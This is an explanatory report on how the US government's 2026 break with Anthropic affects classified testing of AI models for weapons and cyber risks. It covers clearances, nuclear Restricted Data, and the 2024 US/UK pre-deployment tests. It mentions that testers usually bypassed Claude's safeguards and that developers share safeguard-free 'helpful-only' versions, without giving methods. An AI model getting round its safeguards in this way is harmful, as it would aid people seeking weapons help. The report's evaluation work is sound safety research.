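# How Cutting a Developer's Government Ties Affects Classified AI Testing

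## What classified testing adds, and what it depends on

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for abilities that could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. In the United States, some of this testing takes place inside the government's classified system because neither the developer nor the government can do it alone. The developer holds the model and can run it as often as it likes, with refusals switched off if necessary, but it needs the government to judge whether a given answer is dangerous. That judgment depends on secrets that only the government knows, and the government also knows a good deal about who is after them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it went to the government's nuclear specialists because the information is so sensitive that the risk is hard to judge for "a private company acting alone".

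The arrangement works only while the government and the developer are on good terms. In February 2026, the government cut ties with Anthropic, then the only developer whose model ran in the Pentagon's classified cloud. The dispute was over limits the company wanted to put on military use of Claude (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*).

Six government bodies matter most to the testing:

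- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office known until June 2025 as the US AI Safety Institute, is the developers' main point of contact for tests of commercial models.
- The TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes, takes part in tests that bear on national security.
- The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after nuclear weapons, tests models for nuclear and radiological risks.
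- The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, leads on cyberattack, and its director decides which models are capable enough to fall under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian networks and shares with the NSA and the Treasury the task of designing the tests under that order.
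- The Pentagon (the Department of Defense, styled the Department of War since September 2025) is mainly a buyer of models, and it can exclude a supplier from national security systems by designating it a supply chain risk.

### How developers test for dangerous abilities

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. It usually has a fixed set of questions or tasks, a scoring rule and a threshold that the developer sets beforehand. For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic used 33 questions about biological weapons, written by staff at the consultancy Deloitte. Outside experts graded the answers by hand, and Anthropic compared them with answers from people at three levels of training, from science graduates to PhDs in the field. The threshold was expert performance or better on more than 80% of the questions, or at least 27 of the 33. Claude beat the experts on 17. This result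 is less reassuring because Anthropic rated the test's scoring reliability as low, since it relied on human graders.

Many evaluations measure abilities less directly related to weapons than this one does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Microsoft's safety framework, under which the company monitors benchmarks of general abilities, such as mathematical reasoning, for early signs of dangerous ones. Such tests require no secret information, but a mathematics score is only indirect evidence of a weapons risk.

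In red-teaming, which is less structured, people try to draw harmful help or behaviour out of a model and follow up whatever looks promising. For Opus 4, a specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days talking to several versions of the model, then wrote a report on whether its release would help experts to develop new biological threats. The exercise had no pass mark. The specialist found some real help in at least one place, but no overall advance on an earlier Claude model. Red-teamers can find dangers that no question-writer thought of, but they can miss anything they don't know enough to recognise.

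Refusals limit both methods. A released model refuses many dangerous requests and filters block others, so a tester who is refused learns little about whether the model could have answered. An attacker who bypasses the safeguards or steals the model will find out whether it can. Developers therefore also make reduced-safeguard models, which have the refusals and filters weakened or removed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes one such version, called "helpful-only", which has no safeguards.

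Government testers often get these reduced-safeguard versions too, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI. Anthropic explained in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that testers could first develop attacks on an unprotected model and then try them against progressively stronger defences. The unprotected versions also allowed more precise scoring of harmful answers. A reduced-safeguard model is among the most hazardous things a developer can share, so the terms of access matter a great deal.

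### The four things that secrecy makes available

A classified evaluation is a test whose questions, answer key, results or testers' knowledge are secret by law. The fullest public description of what such a test requires is in NSM-25, an October 2024 White House memorandum that President Trump rescinded in June 2026. It directed the Department of Energy to build facilities that could use secret nuclear data and classified threat information, with an interface for human red-teamers and the legal and technical means to bring in companies' models quickly and securely. That list points to four things classified testing adds.

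One is the threat picture, meaning who is trying to do what and where they get stuck. This determines which questions are worth asking. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for developers of the most capable models, held workshops with specialists in the security of civilian nuclear sites. The resulting *Research Update* (2026) concluded that developers without realistic detail about threats and vulnerabilities struggle to trace the paths to harm, design tests and decide what score should worry them.

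The same paper gives the best reason to doubt that secret knowledge is what matters most. For someone who wants a nuclear device, the main obstacle is getting the material, and lack of knowledge is a much smaller one. The Forum therefore suggested that effort might be better spent on the defences of nuclear sites than on the capabilities of models. It also hopes to design nuclear security tests that use no classified information. The paper's argument is a fair objection to putting too much weight on quiz scores, but a weaker one to threat briefings, because a developer could learn from a briefing where the real obstacle lies and whether a model has begun to lower it.

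The answer key for a test about nuclear weapons may itself be classified, even if it was written from public sources. In most fields, information becomes secret only when an official decides it should be. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that nuclear weapons design is different. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about nuclear weapons is Restricted Data from the moment it exists, regardless of who produced it or what sources they used. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a weapon on paper from public material, and the government classified the work. Three years later a court temporarily stopped a magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that a journalist had pieced together from interviews and open sources.

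A developer therefore cannot easily fill the gap by hiring physicists to write its own answer key. The more accurate their key was, the more likely it would be Restricted Data, which they could not freely share within the company. The Act's criminal penalties require intent to injure the United States or reason to believe that the data will be used to do so, but Zhang and Henderson note that the 1979 court required little to meet that standard. A correct answer from the model could fall under the same law.

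Biology has no equivalent of this rule, and much of the relevant knowledge is in journals. Open biology tests can instead fail because models become too good at them. Human experts averaged 22.1% on one virology test that several developers share. Anthropic's model before Opus 4 had already beaten that score, so the test could no longer be used to rule out expert-level ability. The case for a classified key is strongest in nuclear matters and has to be made separately for other fields.

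Experienced testers are harder to replace than documents. Someone who has spent years working on weapons or studying foreign weapons programmes can see that an answer skips the difficult step, or that an innocent-looking question is one that people in a serious programme would ask. When the NNSA's testing of Claude became public in November 2024, an agency official said in Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* that its expertise was "uniquely situated" for such evaluations, and Anthropic's policy lead agreed that the government had expertise the industry lacked. Both had an interest in saying so. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, so outsiders could not measure how much difference the experts made. The claim is still plausible for weapons and intelligence. It is much less plausible for the workings of the models themselves, because the private sector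 has studied safety there far more, as a Semafor columnist argued in August 2026.

Finally, the model has to run on a protected system that also holds the prompts, replies and logs. A tester who types a secret into an ordinary commercial service has disclosed it, and a correct reply may be secret too. Sending the model to such a system is a serious step for the developer, because a stolen copy would give away years of work. The June 2026 order therefore makes government access to the most capable models subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Of the things classified testing adds, this secure access depends most plainly on the developer's goodwill. If the developer does not send the model, the government can still examine the public version, but it cannot examine the version without safeguards or test the model before release.

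Because the tests are secret, cleared testers may find something alarming and be unable to explain it to the engineers who have to fix it. Under the June order, agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", which leaves the decision with the government. Secrecy also leaves the public less informed, because the White House does not plan to release the details of the testing framework it drew up under the order. The Semafor columnist granted the critics' point that nobody approves medicines or tests car safety by secret methods. He replied that the tests exist to give the government an early look at what is coming and were never likely to certify a model as safe. If he is right, secrecy does less harm than the critics fear, but a developer also cannot cite a classified test as proof that its model is safe.

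### Why a grader without the key makes two kinds of mistake

Suppose a tester asks a model about one step in making a weapon, and the model replies with a specific, confident technical claim. The grader has no clearance (the government's permission to see secrets) and works from the open literature. If the claim is in a textbook, the grader can say so. Otherwise, the grader can't tell from the reply whether the model combined scattered public facts into something true and secret, much as Phillips did, or made a mistake that sounds plausible.

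Suppose the model gives 100 such answers, of which 10 are correct. A grader who flags everything unfamiliar catches all 10 but raises 90 false alarms, while one who dismisses everything unfamiliar raises no false alarms but misses all 10. Flagging half at random gives, on average, 45 false alarms and 5 missed dangers. Being more or less cautious only trades one kind of mistake for the other. To reduce both, the grader needs some information about which answers are correct, which a cleared grader has.

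Both mistakes have consequences. Anthropic wrote of its nuclear safeguards that an overcautious system may refuse legitimate engineering coursework, while a permissive one could help people who mean harm. Comparisons between models also become less reliable, because a grader who can judge only plausibility will rate a new model as more dangerous if its answers are better written but no more accurate.

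Two checks partly remedy this. A good physicist can reject answers that break known laws, and a tester can ask the same question many times to see whether the replies agree. But a model that has learned a common published error will repeat it each time, so replies that agree can still be wrong.

How much a model helps an attacker also depends on whether the attacker can check its answers. On one set of biology questions, Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but its score rose to 0.81 when Anthropic took the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic relied on the average, reasoning that an attacker could not tell which attempts were right. That is sensible for a lone amateur, but a well-equipped laboratory might be able to test the answers and keep the good ones, in which case the higher score would be more accurate. Choosing between the two scores therefore requires a threat picture, meaning a view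 of who the attackers are.

### Which ties carry the testing

Governments and developers have several kinds of ties that are easy to confuse. One is a procurement tie, a contract under which the government buys or uses a model. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a procurement tie with the Pentagon. Such a tie can be narrow. This one does not cover the NSA, although the NSA is part of the Pentagon, and serving the NSA would require a new agreement.

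A testing tie is an agreement that lets the government examine a model, whether or not it ever buys it. CAISI's agreements are testing ties. They are voluntary, cover models before and after release, and allow for work in classified settings. Testers looking for dangers examine what harm an outsider could do with a model, whereas an agency considering a purchase checks whether the model will do the job reliably. NSM-25 formally separated the two kinds of testing. It left tests of a model's fitness for national security work to the agencies that might use it and excluded the Commerce Department's testers from that work.

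Joint research is another tie, but it is harder to classify because it can also involve use of the developer's models. For example, Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reported in January 2025 that OpenAI would give about 15,000 scientists associated with the national laboratories access to its models, including one running on a supercomputer at Los Alamos. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* points out that such partnerships carry a risk because sensitive data moves among more organisations with uneven security. Threat briefings, in which officials tell a developer what hostile groups or states are attempting, don't require the developer to share a model.

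On this description, the government could stop buying from a company and keep testing its models, because the agreements are separate and often belong to different departments. In practice, buying and testing rely on much of the same equipment and trust. Anthropic, for instance, used its existing partnership with Amazon's cloud business to prepare Claude for government use. A company that loses its classified contracts may also find it harder to keep the clearances and secure systems that testing requires.

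The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced NSM-25 on 5 June, directs the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other operators of national security systems to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. But it also lets agency heads grant exceptions of up to a year, and the possible grounds include test and evaluation arrangements and threat intelligence sharing. The drafters evidently saw that cutting off a supplier could also end testing and warnings, and thought these might be worth keeping. An exception still requires a willing agency head, who must report it to the White House. An unpaid agreement with CAISI may well fall outside the memorandum, since it is not a contract to supply a national security system. Whether ending procurement also ends testing, joint research and threat briefings therefore depends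 on what agencies and companies did after February 2026.

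## How a developer gains access to classified information

A company needs a sponsor to get clearance for US classified information and cannot apply on its own. The sponsor must be a federal agency or an already cleared contractor, and it has to show that specific work requires access to the information. A developer in a dispute with its sponsor may therefore lose both the work and the grounds for its access.

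The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), Part 117 of Title 32 of the federal regulations, sets the rules for contractors' access to classified information. Five security authorities apply them: the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence. Each oversees its own contractors and can also oversee those of other agencies. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does this work for the Pentagon and cleared Anthropic.

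### The steps to a clearance

The first step is sponsorship. DCSA's *Submitting a Sponsorship Request* explains that officials check whether the company has a legitimate need to see classified information to perform a classified contract. DCSA was rejecting 53% of requests at this stage in March 2023, according to Jones's *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance*, a guide on a job board for cleared workers.

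A "classified contract" can be a purchase, licence, grant or other agreement that requires the company to see secrets. *Facility Clearance Process*, Fredette's presentation for US Special Operations Command, lists a cooperative research and development agreement among the documents that can support a request. Under such an agreement, a federal laboratory contributes staff or equipment to joint work but no money. A testing agreement can therefore support a facility clearance in principle, even if the government buys nothing. However, the company's own staff must need to see the secrets. If officials run the secret part of a test alone and the developer only hands over a model, the developer has no such need and therefore no grounds for a clearance.

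DCSA then vets the company. *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, the section of Part 117 on facility clearances, requires the company to be American, operate in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct. The company must also not pose what the security authority judges to be "an unacceptable risk to national security interests". It must continue to meet these conditions to keep its clearance.

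The government looks most closely at foreign influence. The company declares its foreign ties on a standard form, and the remedy depends on how much power the foreign party has. If a foreign shareholder has too few votes to put anyone on the board, a board resolution excluding that shareholder from classified matters may be enough. If the shareholder is entitled to a seat but does not control the company, the government can ask for a security agreement and a cleared American outside director. If a foreign owner controls the company, American citizens may have to vote the shares on its behalf. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April, named Google and Amazon Web Services as the only publicly held companies with 10% or more of its stock. That rules out a stake of that size held by a listed foreign company, but not smaller foreign stakes or private foreign investors.

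The company must have a senior official responsible for its classified work, a security officer and an official who watches for insider threats, all cleared to the same level as the company. The authority may require other senior people to be cleared too, or let the company formally exclude them from access to classified information.

Other employees need a personnel clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know the particular information, so a clearance alone doesn't let a researcher browse classified material. Background checks can be slow. Jones puts the time for a Top Secret case at 220 days in late fiscal 2025, against a government target of 75. Temporary clearances can shorten the wait, but they don't give access to every category of classified information.

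Even a cleared company may not keep classified information on its premises until the authority has separately approved how the company will protect it. Working at the government's site avoids the need for storage, but the company would still need a "non-possessing" facility clearance, according to AUECO's *How to become a cleared facility* (2022), a presentation for universities. Computers need their own approval, and DCSA's *Assessment and Authorization Process Manual* (2020) explains how cleared contractors get a classified system assessed and authorized. This approval is a serious obstacle for an AI developer because the system must be powerful enough to run a large model and secure enough to hold its replies.

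### Separate rules for nuclear secrets

A Top Secret clearance does not by itself give access to files on nuclear weapons, which are Restricted Data. *Safeguarding Classified Information Within Industry*, part of the Energy Department's purchasing rules, defines that category to include the design of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material, such as plutonium, and the use of that material to generate energy.

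Under the supplement to Part 117, the Energy Department alone decides how this information must be classified, handled and protected. Only four agencies can grant access to the Restricted Data they hold: the Energy Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Pentagon and NASA. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is not among them, so an agreement with CAISI cannot by itself give a developer access to weapons data. One of the four agencies must grant that access, which for model testing has meant the Energy Department and its NNSA.

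The Energy Department has its own personnel clearances, L and Q, whose background checks correspond to those for Secret and Top Secret. A person needs further certification to see some weapons data, which is grouped into "Sigma" categories. A company with a Pentagon facility clearance can avoid much of the paperwork, because the two departments accept each other's clearances in most circumstances under a rule in the Federal Register (2002).

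Anyone with access to Restricted Data who produces something that might contain it must submit it to a person trained to classify documents, even if every fact came from the open literature. This rule could easily cover a tester's notes on a model's replies to nuclear questions. Ordinary classified information can be given a date on which it becomes public, but Restricted Data stays secret until an authorized Energy official decides otherwise. Sharing it with another country requires a formal agreement between the two governments, so a developer cannot on its own pass a nuclear finding to a foreign testing institute.

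### Anthropic's clearance and Claude Gov

DCSA, the Pentagon's security agency, vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August in the company's suit against the government, lists this as an undisputed fact. The court gave no date for the grant, but it noted that Anthropic's contractual limits on military use were already in force. Those limits, which the Pentagon later treated as a danger, did not prevent the clearance.

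In June 2025, the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, authorized Claude for the most sensitive unclassified cloud work (FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5). Neither this product authorization nor the company's facility clearance put Claude on a classified network. Anthropic said in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that partnerships with national security contractors since 2024 had brought Claude into the classified systems of the Pentagon and other agencies.

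The Pentagon has used a special line of models, Claude Gov, on those partners' platforms since March 2025. Anthropic built them using feedback from national security agencies, which wanted better handling of classified material, stronger performance in certain languages and better analysis of cybersecurity data. Claude Gov is less likely than ordinary Claude to refuse to work on a classified document. It resembles a reduced-safeguard model in this respect, but it is a working product rather than a test version, and it keeps some safeguards and came with terms of use. The Pentagon's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

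Once a Claude Gov model was running, Anthropic could not read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The model had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not access the scores and the monitor could not intervene. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing its terms. Cloud providers and the Pentagon tested each new model before it went into service, while Anthropic's role was to respond to feedback and requests. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no back door into its models, although the Pentagon had at first argued that it might.

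Anthropic can monitor its commercial service for harmful use as it happens. It heard from the Pentagon how well the model performed but had no record of what users asked, so ending the sale did not cut off any threat information from users. The more likely loss is indirect. A classified contract gives a company a reason to keep its clearances, and cleared employees are the easiest people for officials to brief.

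### When the sponsoring contract ends

Under the eCFR text, a facility clearance stays in force after a contract ends, until the security authority acts in one of three ways.

| Action | Grounds | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative termination | The company no longer needs access to secrets | Clearance ends; company returns or disposes of classified material |
| Revocation | The company cannot or will not protect secrets, or cannot comply with the security rules | Clearance ends; company returns or disposes of classified material |
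| Invalidation | No general grounds listed; unresolved foreign influence is one | No new classified contracts; existing work continues if the agency concerned agrees |

Losing a contract seems to lead to administrative termination of a developer's clearance only if the developer has no other classified work. A related regulation, reproduced by CustomsMobile, likewise refers to a company keeping its eligibility for the period of the agreement or for as long as it needs access. A developer could therefore lose its Pentagon contract but keep its clearance because it does classified testing for the Energy Department.

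DCSA has to coordinate with the agencies concerned before terminating a clearance, but it makes the decision itself. DCSA is part of the Pentagon, so if a developer has fallen out with the Pentagon, as Anthropic has, another department that still wanted to work with the developer would need the Pentagon's cooperation.

The rule sets no deadline. DC Security Clearance Consultants, a firm that advises on clearances, wrote on its website that DCSA's predecessor ended facility clearances after a year without a classified contract. The page is undated and describes an older practice, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests companies had some time to find other work.

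Employees can lose access to classified information without losing their eligibility for it. Access ends when the work stops, because they no longer have a need to know. DCSA lets a company keep cleared employees on its records without access while it can reasonably expect them to need it again. After that, the company must debrief them. If employees who still work there need access again, the company can restore it without a new investigation, provided the old one is current and nothing adverse has come up. A break of a few months may therefore do little lasting damage, but a longer one could mean waiting for new investigations, particularly if cleared staff have left.

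The Department of Energy's procedure is stricter. When a contract closes, the department asks, in its *Security Activity Closeout Certification* (2024), for confirmation that all personnel clearances tied to the contract have ended, except for people who need theirs for another active contract.

### What happened to Anthropic's clearance

In its complaint of 9 March 2026, the latest direct statement on its clearances, Anthropic said that the government had consistently provided the clearances its personnel needed for classified work and that these "remain in place today". The President had ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology ten days earlier, and the Pentagon had formally designated it a supply chain risk several days before the complaint. That statement does not mention the company's facility clearance, but contractor employees cannot see classified information unless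 their company is cleared, so the facility clearance was very probably still in force.

The public court record does not establish what happened after that. The factual background in Anthropic's April brief and the District Court's August account of the undisputed facts both report that DCSA granted the clearance, and neither mentions a suspension or withdrawal. Revocation before the August ruling looks unlikely, because both sides had reason to mention it. Anthropic was listing the harm it had suffered, and the government was short of evidence that the company was dangerous. An administrative termination for lack of work is harder to rule out, because it would not have helped either side's case much. Anthropic's publicity would not settle the matter either, since contractors may not use a facility clearance for promotion.

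If Anthropic did keep its facility clearance, that is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's case. In its memorandum of 2 March, the Pentagon called Anthropic "an unacceptable national security threat", and a company can keep a facility clearance only if it does not pose an unacceptable national security risk. The Pentagon could reply that it was worried about Anthropic tampering with a model, whereas a clearance is mainly about keeping secrets. These concerns do differ, but the condition on national security risk is broad enough to cover both.

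### Limits that remain for a cleared developer

Even a developer on excellent terms with the government can't get its whole research staff cleared in advance in case a test turns up something that needs their skills. The eCFR rules require companies to limit clearance requests to the minimum number of people needed for the work and forbid them to build up "a cache of cleared employees". If the right specialist on a safety team is uncleared, the developer has to show a need for the clearance and wait for it.

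Employees who are not US citizens have a much harder time getting access. They can get only limited access, and only in rare cases, when they have unusual skills that a specific contract urgently needs and no suitable American is readily available. This access excludes Top Secret information, Restricted Data and intelligence, which are most of what a nuclear test or a serious threat briefing would involve. If the employee who best understands how a model learned something is not a citizen, that employee may therefore not be allowed to know what the model did.

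The Pentagon raised concerns about Anthropic's foreign staff during the dispute. AIChief's *Pentagon Anthropic nearly aligned court filing reveals* reports that a company witness named Ramasamy replied that Anthropic's personnel go through the government's own clearance vetting. This addresses the concern about cleared employees, but not about colleagues whose citizenship makes them ineligible for clearance. Ramasamy added that, to his knowledge, Anthropic was the only AI company whose cleared staff did development work themselves. If he was right, this gave Anthropic an unusual advantage, because its cleared developers could discuss classified findings without a go-between.

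Even when a developer has cleared testers, their findings are hard to use. To correct a dangerous answer precisely, the training team would want the prompt, the reply and an explanation of why the reply is right, and any of these may be secret. If a tester can say only that the model reveals too much about a subject, the team can make it refuse all questions on that subject, but that blocks legitimate ones too. The team would also struggle to confirm that the correction had worked, because it would not have the right answers to check against.

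An engineer with a security clearance can understand the finding but still cannot type it into an ordinary company computer or explain it to uncleared colleagues. Training a model directly on the classified answers would be worse, because it would require an approved system and might leave the secrets in the finished model. Developers are therefore more likely to respond with broad measures, such as stricter filters, than with precise changes to what a model knows.

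Briefings can partly make up for a developer's lack of a facility clearance. Part 117 leaves agencies free to give classified information to any individual they choose under other rules, outside the contractor programme, so an official could brief the developer's chief executive or head of safety. Agencies can also request a limited facility clearance for one narrowly defined contract or circumstance, if they formally accept the risk.

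Someone who has had a briefing can act on it without explaining why, for instance by delaying a release or moving staff onto a problem. Under the eCFR rules for cleared companies, the senior official responsible for classified work is expected to make decisions based on classified threat reporting. But colleagues then have to carry out instructions without being able to examine the reasons, and a single briefing soon goes out of date as models and attackers improve.

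Declassified summaries can reach more people, because the government removes the secrets so that a developer's uncleared engineers can use them. The NNSA, for example, prepared a list of nuclear warning signs to share with Anthropic. Declassifying Restricted Data requires the Energy Department's approval. Deciding how much detail to include is difficult, because a summary that identifies the exact answer to suppress may reveal the secret, while one that names only a general subject leaves the engineers guessing what to suppress. Summaries probably work best for filters, which must recognise suspicious conversations but do not have to determine whether each technical claim is true.

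Neither method requires the government to buy anything, and an agency can use both with a company that has lost its facility clearance. The law therefore allowed officials to keep warning Anthropic after February 2026, but did not require it.

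## The first testing agreements with the Commerce Department, 2023 to 2025

Pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body examines a model before its public release, began in the United States as unclassified work. The Commerce Department did this work through a new civilian institute and had no authority to require anyone to provide a model.

### From pledges to agreements

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would test their models before release, partly with independent experts. By August 2024, 16 companies had made the pledges, according to FedScoop. The companies did not specify in the pledges who the experts would be or what they would see.

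President Biden's executive order of October 2023 expanded the government's role in AI testing. It directed NIST to write guidelines and benchmarks for measuring harmful capabilities, for example in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and to work with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation to make testing facilities available. The order also required developers of the largest models to report the results of their own safety tests to the Commerce Department, which they could do without handing over a model. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

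The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and set it up the following February, a former staff member told Lawfare. In April 2024 the institute agreed to test models jointly with its British counterpart, according to MeriTalk. The British institute, which was further along, tested a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June and shared the results with the Americans. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* argued that the testers had probably had only shallow access, since Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access. That is a guess from Anthropic's silence, but the post also made the sound warning that testers with such limited access can miss dangerous abilities that users, with far more time, later find.

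On 29 August 2024 the US institute announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says the institute would receive major new models from both companies before and after release, and would do joint research with them on measuring and reducing risks. SC Magazine reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was important for this to happen at the national level. A voluntary national scheme had an obvious appeal for OpenAI, which opposed a bill California's legislature passed that same week to impose safety duties on developers of large models.

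### What each side gave and received

The government got early access to the models, often including versions with reduced safeguards, and the companies got free expert testing, with the findings delivered before launch. The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, so neither side had an enforceable duty. A company could withhold a model from testing or release one that had tested poorly.

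NSM-25, the Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), did not change this arrangement. If an agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute was to tell the developer and pass on any recommended remedies, but the memorandum gave it no power to stop the release.

Developers don't want competitors to learn about unreleased models, and governments don't want to publish instructions for misusing them, so much of the work has stayed confidential. NIST said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models that were still unreleased.

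Despite the confidentiality, NSM-25 directed the institute to share what it learned about risks from developers' models with the President's national security adviser at the White House and, where appropriate, with other agencies.

### How the 2024 memorandum divided the testing

Biden signed NSM-25 on 24 October 2024, eight weeks after the institute announced its agreements. The memorandum made the institute the developers' main point of contact and divided the testing by subject and secrecy. The dates below are calculated from the number of days the memorandum allowed for each task.

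| Risk | Unclassified testing | Classified testing | Deadlines for the classified work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | AI Safety Institute | NSA, through its AI Security Center | Ability to test by 21 February 2025 |
| Nuclear and radiological | Department of Energy, mainly the NNSA | Department of Energy, mainly the NNSA | Ability to test by 21 February 2025; first evaluations by 22 April |
| Chemical and biological | AI Safety Institute | No lead agency; Energy, Homeland Security and the institute to draw up a plan | Plan by 22 May 2025; pilot project at Energy by 21 July |
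| Autonomous harmful behaviour | AI Safety Institute | None specified | None |

The nuclear instructions were the most detailed, and the NNSA was already testing Claude. The classified chemical and biological work was the least developed. One difficulty was that a government testing whether a model can help design a pathogen may appear to be designing one itself. The Biden administration asked the planners for safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for weapons development.

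Agencies that tested models for safety had 30 days to send their results to the institute, subject to the rules on classified information. In principle this gave one civilian office an overview of all the testing, though its staff would need the right clearances to read the most sensitive results.

All the deadlines in the table fell after Biden left office. Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on his first day but left NSM-25 in place until June 2026, so the division of labour lasted more than 16 months longer than the order it came from.

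The institute also needed to borrow experts, so on 20 November 2024 it set up the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it chaired. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members: the Pentagon, including its digital and AI office and the NSA; the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories; Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. The members were to develop tests and assess risks together, and to take part in red-teaming. The Trump administration kept the taskforce, which had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026.

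### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The American and British institutes published reports on two joint pre-deployment tests in late 2024. One covered an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October, and the other OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Both models are long out of date, but the reports show in unusual detail what a testing agreement produced.

*US AISI and UK AISI Joint Pre-Deployment Test* (2024) describes how the US and UK AI Safety Institutes tested Claude. Staff first ran trial versions of the tests on a small set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults that might have limited the model's performance. They corrected the prompts and software, ran the full tests, reviewed the results and wrote them up. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two compared methods and findings.

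For many tasks, the testers ran the model as an agent. Their software sent it a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of its previous actions. The model proposed an action, the software carried it out in an isolated computer environment, and the cycle repeated until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. In the American hacking test of o1, each model had ten attempts at each of 40 public challenges and passed a challenge if it succeeded at least once. This rule is reasonable for hacking because an attacker can see whether a break-in has worked.

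The main scores were as follows. "Best other" is the highest score among the models that the institutes used for comparison.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best other, November | o1 | Best other, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
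| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The o1 score for apprentice-level hacking comes from the US and UK AI Safety Institutes' technical report, *US AISI and UK AISI Joint Pre-Deployment Test* (2024). NIST's summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, gives 36%, which would put o1 ten points behind the best comparison model instead of level with it. The technical report is more likely to be right, since the summary was drawn from it.

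Some of the differences are tiny. On the American hacking challenges, Claude solved 13 of 40 (32.5%) and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%). That gap is much smaller than the standard error, which is about 7.5 percentage points for a score of 35% on 40 pass-or-fail tasks. The result for o1 is firmer because it solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them did.

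The testers compared o1 with the same four models they had used in the Claude test, including the upgraded Claude, so the two reports also show how much scores can vary between tests. The best score among those four was 35% on the American hacking challenges both times. But their best score rose from 36% to 46% on the British apprentice tasks and from 47% to 58% on general reasoning, and fell from 57% to 49% on improving machine-learning models. The models had not changed, so the shifts must come from the testers' software, the choice of tasks or chance. A ten-point gap between models in different reports is therefore weak evidence that one is more capable than the other.

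The US institute tested the models on biology with a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. Claude did much worse than human experts on everything except reading tables, but with software tools it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Tools also helped o1 on similar questions. The UK institute did not publish its biology findings on either model.

Both institutes also tried to bypass Claude's safeguards, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that they usually succeeded. The o1 test did not include attempts to bypass safeguards. The version of o1 that OpenAI supplied lacked some of the protections planned for release, and it had trouble using tools, so the testers had to adapt their software. A better-optimised version might have scored higher.

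Both reports say only that testers had access for a "limited period", and both warn against treating the results as a sign that a model is safe or fit for release. Later testing periods were short. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that Claude compiled and a person spot-checked, quotes Anthropic as saying that CAISI had one week with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, including at least two or three days of red-teaming. CAISI also had a week with Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most such evaluations.

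The companies saw the findings before release, but the public did not see them until 28 days after Claude launched and 13 days after o1 did. OpenAI mentioned the government tests in its report on o1 but left out the results. The system worked as an early warning to officials and developers, but it was much less useful to anyone deciding whether to use a model at launch.

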